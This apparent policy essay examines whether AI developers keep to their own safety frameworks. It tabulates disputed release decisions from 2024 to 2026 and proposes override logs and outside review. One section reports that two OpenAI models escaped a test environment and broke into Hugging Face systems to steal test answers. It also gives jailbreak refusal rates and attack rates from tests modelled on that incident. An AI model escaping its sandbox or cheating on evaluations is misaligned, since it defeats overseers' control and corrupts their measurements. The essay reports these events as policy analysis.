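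*OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI called the wording "ambiguous" and said it had meant the safeguards to apply only to models that could also work independently for long periods. GPT-5.3-Codex could not, according to OpenAI's tests and its Safety Advisory Group, but the company conceded that it had no definitive way to measure this. The Midas Project replied that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already topped public rankings for completing tasks autonomously, and that OpenAI should have clarified the rule before the release. California's attorney general would not confirm or deny an investigation.

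OpenAI handled the two uncertainties in opposite ways: it was cautious about hacking but possibly permissive about independence. It couldn't show that the model was dangerous at hacking, but assumed that it was, which triggered safeguards it had ready. It couldn't properly measure the model's independence either, but assumed that the model was safe in that respect, so it didn't have to add new safeguards.

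Google's case concerns a late safety report. On 12 February 2026, it released an updated version of Deep Think, a reasoning mode for its Gemini 3 model, which scored 84.6% on a test of abstract puzzles, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Google's framework calls for new evaluations after a material increase in performance. When the Midas Project asked for them, Google answered that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro, so the existing evaluations applied. It later said that further tests had confirmed the model was safe to launch. A week after the release, it published a safety document for a new model, Gemini 3.1 Pro. Gallagher infers that Deep Think had been running on that model all along. That is plausible, but Google's second answer, if true, would mean that it had done the testing and only published the report late.

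Anthropic has faced a similar complaint about Claude Mythos, a model it first gave only to selected partners in spring 2026. *Anthropic did not publish a “risk discussion” of Mythos when required* argues that the company missed its own 30-day deadline for explaining the risks of a model in internal use. The post also questions why the partner release didn't count as a public one, though it allows that there might be a principled reason.

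### Astra and the summer of 2026

In July 2026, two OpenAI models broke out of a closed test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company, to steal the answers to the test they were taking. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had just released, and the other was a more capable unreleased model. Several experts interviewed for *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has…* (Nolan, 2026) thought the models had reached the Critical level, at which OpenAI's framework requires a halt in development.

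OpenAI did not directly answer Nolan's question about this and pointed to a review then under way. In August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) stated that the company had assessed its previous models, including Sol, as High, but did not explain why the break-in fell short of Critical. Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project thought the models had met the definition but acknowledged that its wording left room for dispute. One part of the definition requires a model to find unknown flaws "of all severity levels", and it isn't clear that the flaws in this attack qualified.

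The same August post was mainly about another model, Astra. OpenAI had concluded the night before that it could not rule out Critical hacking ability in Astra, and it paused internal work on the model that did not meet new security controls. It had also stopped some training for two weeks after the July incident, and it kept its largest planned training run on hold.

Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) described the slowdown as required by the framework. Whether it was depends on how one reads the framework's duty to halt. If the duty begins only once a model is known to be Critical, OpenAI did more than it had to. If it begins when the company can't rule out that a model is Critical, OpenAI should have halted all development of Astra until it had specified the safeguards, but it let work that met the new controls continue. Those controls may have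 counted as the required specification, in which case the halt could have ended almost immediately.

OpenAI restarted the large training run on 28 August. Four days later, it declared in *Path to Astra* (2026) that Astra was Critical and that its safeguards were good enough for release, with tighter limits on who could use its most advanced hacking abilities. It reported that Astra refused 91.5% of attempts to trick it into giving forbidden help with hacking, compared with 59% for Sol. Further filters were meant to catch the rest. In tests modelled on the July incident, Sol without its usual safeguards tried to attack the surrounding systems 56% of the time, and Astra never did. But OpenAI chose the tests, judged the results and decided what was sufficient, while also revising the framework.

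The pause was still the most expensive precaution on this list up to that point. OpenAI reported "great cost and delays" to its research and estimated that its new monitoring would increase the computing power used by the monitored work by about 20%.

Anthropic announced in August that it would not release an internal model called Model 2. It was not slowing development in general, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). The decision may have had little to do with safety, since thezvi suggests Model 2 could be specialised for internal tasks. Anthropic's November pause in general releases is a clearer example of an exception made for safety.

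### Why nobody can calculate an override rate

The table leaves out Model 2 because the motive is unclear. It also leaves out the contractor filters because nobody appears to have decided to turn them off.

| Date | Decision | Direction | When the developer gave a reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Anthropic reports late and incomplete tests | Permissive, minor | Afterwards |
| May 2025 | Anthropic narrows its security standard | Permissive, by changing the rule | With the change |
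| May 2025 | Anthropic applies stricter safeguards to Opus 4 | Protective, but required | At launch |
| July 2025 | OpenAI treats ChatGPT agent as High | Protective | At launch |
| August 2025 | xAI releases Grok Code Fast 1 above its limit | Permissive, though xAI disagrees | Date unclear |
| February 2026 | OpenAI releases GPT-5.3-Codex | Disputed | At launch, and again after the complaint |
| February 2026 | Anthropic reports on sabotage by Opus 4.6 | Protective | Before launch |
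| February 2026 | Google updates Deep Think | Disputed | When asked |
| February 2026 | Anthropic drops its promise to pause | Permissive, by changing the rule | With the change |
| Spring 2026 | Anthropic gives partners Mythos | Disputed | Unclear |
| May 2026 | Anthropic rewrites its weapons threshold | Permissive, by changing the rule | With the change |
| July 2026 | OpenAI treats the models in the break-in as below Critical | Disputed | Partly, in August |
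| August 2026 | OpenAI pauses some work on Astra | Protective, partly required | During the pause |
| November 2026 | Anthropic pauses general releases | Protective | Within weeks |

By this count, five decisions were protective, five were permissive and four are disputed. Three of the permissive decisions were changes to the rule. The number of permissive departures is two if rule changes are excluded and the developers are right about every disputed case, and nine if rule changes are included and the critics are right.

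The total number of decisions is even less certain. Suppose a company releases 12 models in a year and checks each one in four areas of danger. Three known departures would be a rate of 25% per release but 6% per check. Some policies also require decisions about training runs and internal uses, and no company publishes the total. Even a complete record would include too few decisions to give a precise rate. With one departure in 20 decisions, the observed rate is 5%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.1% to 25%.

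Disclosure is also selective. Companies announced all five protective decisions themselves, while outsiders raised all four disputes. Anthropic accounts for eight of the fourteen rows, probably because it publishes more about itself than its rivals do. Gallagher cites a finding that 12 companies published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, but only four appear in the table. The others may have fully followed their policies, or nobody may have checked whether they did.

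### Developers compared with judges and lenders

AI developers are most like the loan officers whose bonus led them to approve more and worse loans. A developer also earns money by going ahead with a release, and other people would bear much of the harm from a bad one.

Holden Karnofsky helped to design Anthropic's original policy. According to Gallagher, he wrote that it created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities", because crossing a threshold could have forced a slowdown while competitors carried on. He doesn't think that Anthropic made unreasonable judgments as a result. But the pressure he describes affects how a company interprets its test results, and a company that gave in to it would leave no exception on record.

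An AI developer both writes the rule and makes exceptions to it, so in some ways it is more like the bank than the loan officer. But a bank learns within a year or two how many of its loans went bad, and regulators make it hold capital against losses.

Developers get much less feedback. If each release carried a 1% chance of catastrophe, a company would have an 82% chance of making 20 releases without one, so a clean record would be very weak evidence about its judgment. Near misses are more informative. OpenAI learned within weeks from the Hugging Face break-in that its test environments were too weak, and Anthropic had the contractor transcripts to check. A company that wants to know whether its exceptions were wise should probably study such incidents.

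Unlike in bail, there is also no reason to presume that the rule is better than the override, because the thresholds aren't based on past cases. The company's staff may know a good deal that the people who set a threshold did not. The trial with business suppliers found that overrides helped most where the model had little data, and there is little data on advanced AI. But suppliers bear their own losses, which gave them good reason to use their knowledge honestly.

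The bail results therefore can't be applied to AI executives. The evidence about incentives and how people get around rules applies better, because pretrial officers, loan officers and Polish clerks could all change a tool's inputs when overriding it openly was awkward.

### Reputation and liability

AI companies also have reputations to lose, and they can be sued, so perhaps they should lean towards caution as judges do.

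NTI's *Risky Business* praised OpenAI's classification of ChatGPT agent as a model for other developers, so caution can earn a company credit. After the July break-in, OpenAI paused training at considerable cost and asked California for stricter rules, including mandatory monitoring of models during development. thezvi, who is often critical, thinks Anthropic's and OpenAI's release decisions have seemed good so far. He expects them to act on an obvious danger even if the model is below a threshold, and to find a way around a threshold that a model crosses harmlessly.

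OpenAI may also have had other motives for seeking stricter rules. In *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) quotes Darren Kimura, who runs a company that sells AI control systems. He argued that the rules could protect OpenAI from smaller competitors that can't afford to comply, but also that such protections may be needed. A year earlier, OpenAI had warned that compliance costs fall hardest on young companies.

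The earlier model of blame, with its cut-off of N / (N + H), shows how far reputation could help. N is the loss from a needless delay and H is the loss from a harmful release. If N is 1 and H is 99 for the public, the public's cut-off is 1%. A company in a race might lose 4 from a delay and bear only 16 of the harm, which puts its cut-off at 20%. If lawsuits and public anger raised its share of the harm to 76, its cut-off would fall to 5%. That is a large improvement, but the company would still accept five times as much risk as the public.

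California's penalty of up to $1 million per violation adds little to H for OpenAI, which Gallagher values at $730 billion. Private lawsuits after a serious accident could cost far more, but a company can't pay more than it owns, and the worst harms would exceed that amount.

Concern for reputation also influences only decisions that people can see. The contractor filters were off for eleven months without hurting Anthropic's reputation, because nobody knew. OpenAI's largest pause came after an incident that made headlines, although *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (Axios, 2026) reports that the company insisted its new measures were not simply a reaction to it. Bail judges fear bad press because a crime by a released defendant is easy to trace to the judge who released him. An attack planned with the help of an AI model may be much harder to trace to one decision about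 safeguards.

Concern for their reputation probably makes developers careful about visible, recent dangers, but it is less likely to affect how they read an ambiguous test or word a footnote.

### What the evidence suggests for design

Nobody has tested any of the following measures at an AI company. "Supported" means a direct test in another field favors the measure, "plausible" means the evidence for it is indirect, and "untested" means there is only an argument for it.

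A company could plausibly let staff hold back a model with a one-line note, but require a full reason and a second approval to release one against the rule. Allegheny County's approval rule is one-sided in the same way. Applying the stricter procedure in both directions would discourage caution, which commercial pressure already discourages. The procedure should also cover relaxed thresholds, competitor clauses and decisions to treat an inconclusive test as showing no danger, or staff will use those routes instead. No trial has compared a one-sided requirement with a two-sided one.

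There is limited evidence for asking for a reason before the decision. Chinese judges who wrote their reasons before deciding were less swayed by irrelevant facts, but judges who only waited did about as well. A developer could write down, before the final tests, which results would make it hold the model back. If OpenAI had published its reading of the rule on long-range autonomy before it tested GPT-5.3-Codex, critics could still have disliked the rule, but they couldn't have suspected that OpenAI chose the reading to fit the launch. The clinical trials suggest that requiring written reasons can make departures rarer while the requirement lasts, but they don't show that the remaining departures would be better.

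An outside reader with the power to object is a plausible safeguard, but Anthropic has tried outside readers without that power. Anthropic (2025) asked METR to review a pilot report on sabotage, and published the review. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) concluded that the February 2026 risk report did not adequately support its rating of the danger from automated research as very low. The criticism was useful to the public, but under Anthropic's policy a reviewer can't stop anything.

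Anthropic had one of its own models review its August report. The Next Web reports that the model, Mythos 5, took 24 minutes and produced three criticisms, including that one section was "more reassuring than the full record supports". Anthropic called the criticisms fair and published the report without fixing the problems. The Long-Term Benefit Trust could have demanded an outside review but had not.

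A reader who is blamed only for disasters might object to every release, just as frightened judges detain too many defendants. One way to limit this is to let an objection delay a release for a few weeks and require the board to answer it in writing. The reader would also need a standard to apply. Gallagher points to accounting, where a specialist board writes the rules for companies' accounts under a federal regulator's oversight. Neither idea has been tested for AI.

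It is also untested whether a public log with denominators improves decisions, but without one nobody can measure those decisions. Suppose a company made 50 checks in a year, and its rules called for holding the model back in 10 and allowed it to proceed in 40. If the company went ahead in 3 of the 10 and held back in 2 of the 40, its permissive override rate was 30% and its protective override rate was 5%. Publishing those counts would reveal no dangerous details. The log should include internal uses and large training runs, and separately list cases where the company could not tell whether a model had crossed a threshold. The company should add each incident to the entry for the decision that preceded it, so that readers can eventually see which reasons proved sound.

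A company could also agree not to apply a looser rule to any model already in training. thezvi argues that developers should need much stronger grounds to change a rule when a decision is pending, and should sometimes keep to a threshold they now think is mistaken. Such an agreement is untested, and it would occasionally make a company follow a bad rule. But the company could still make an exception and explain it, and the exception would appear in the log.
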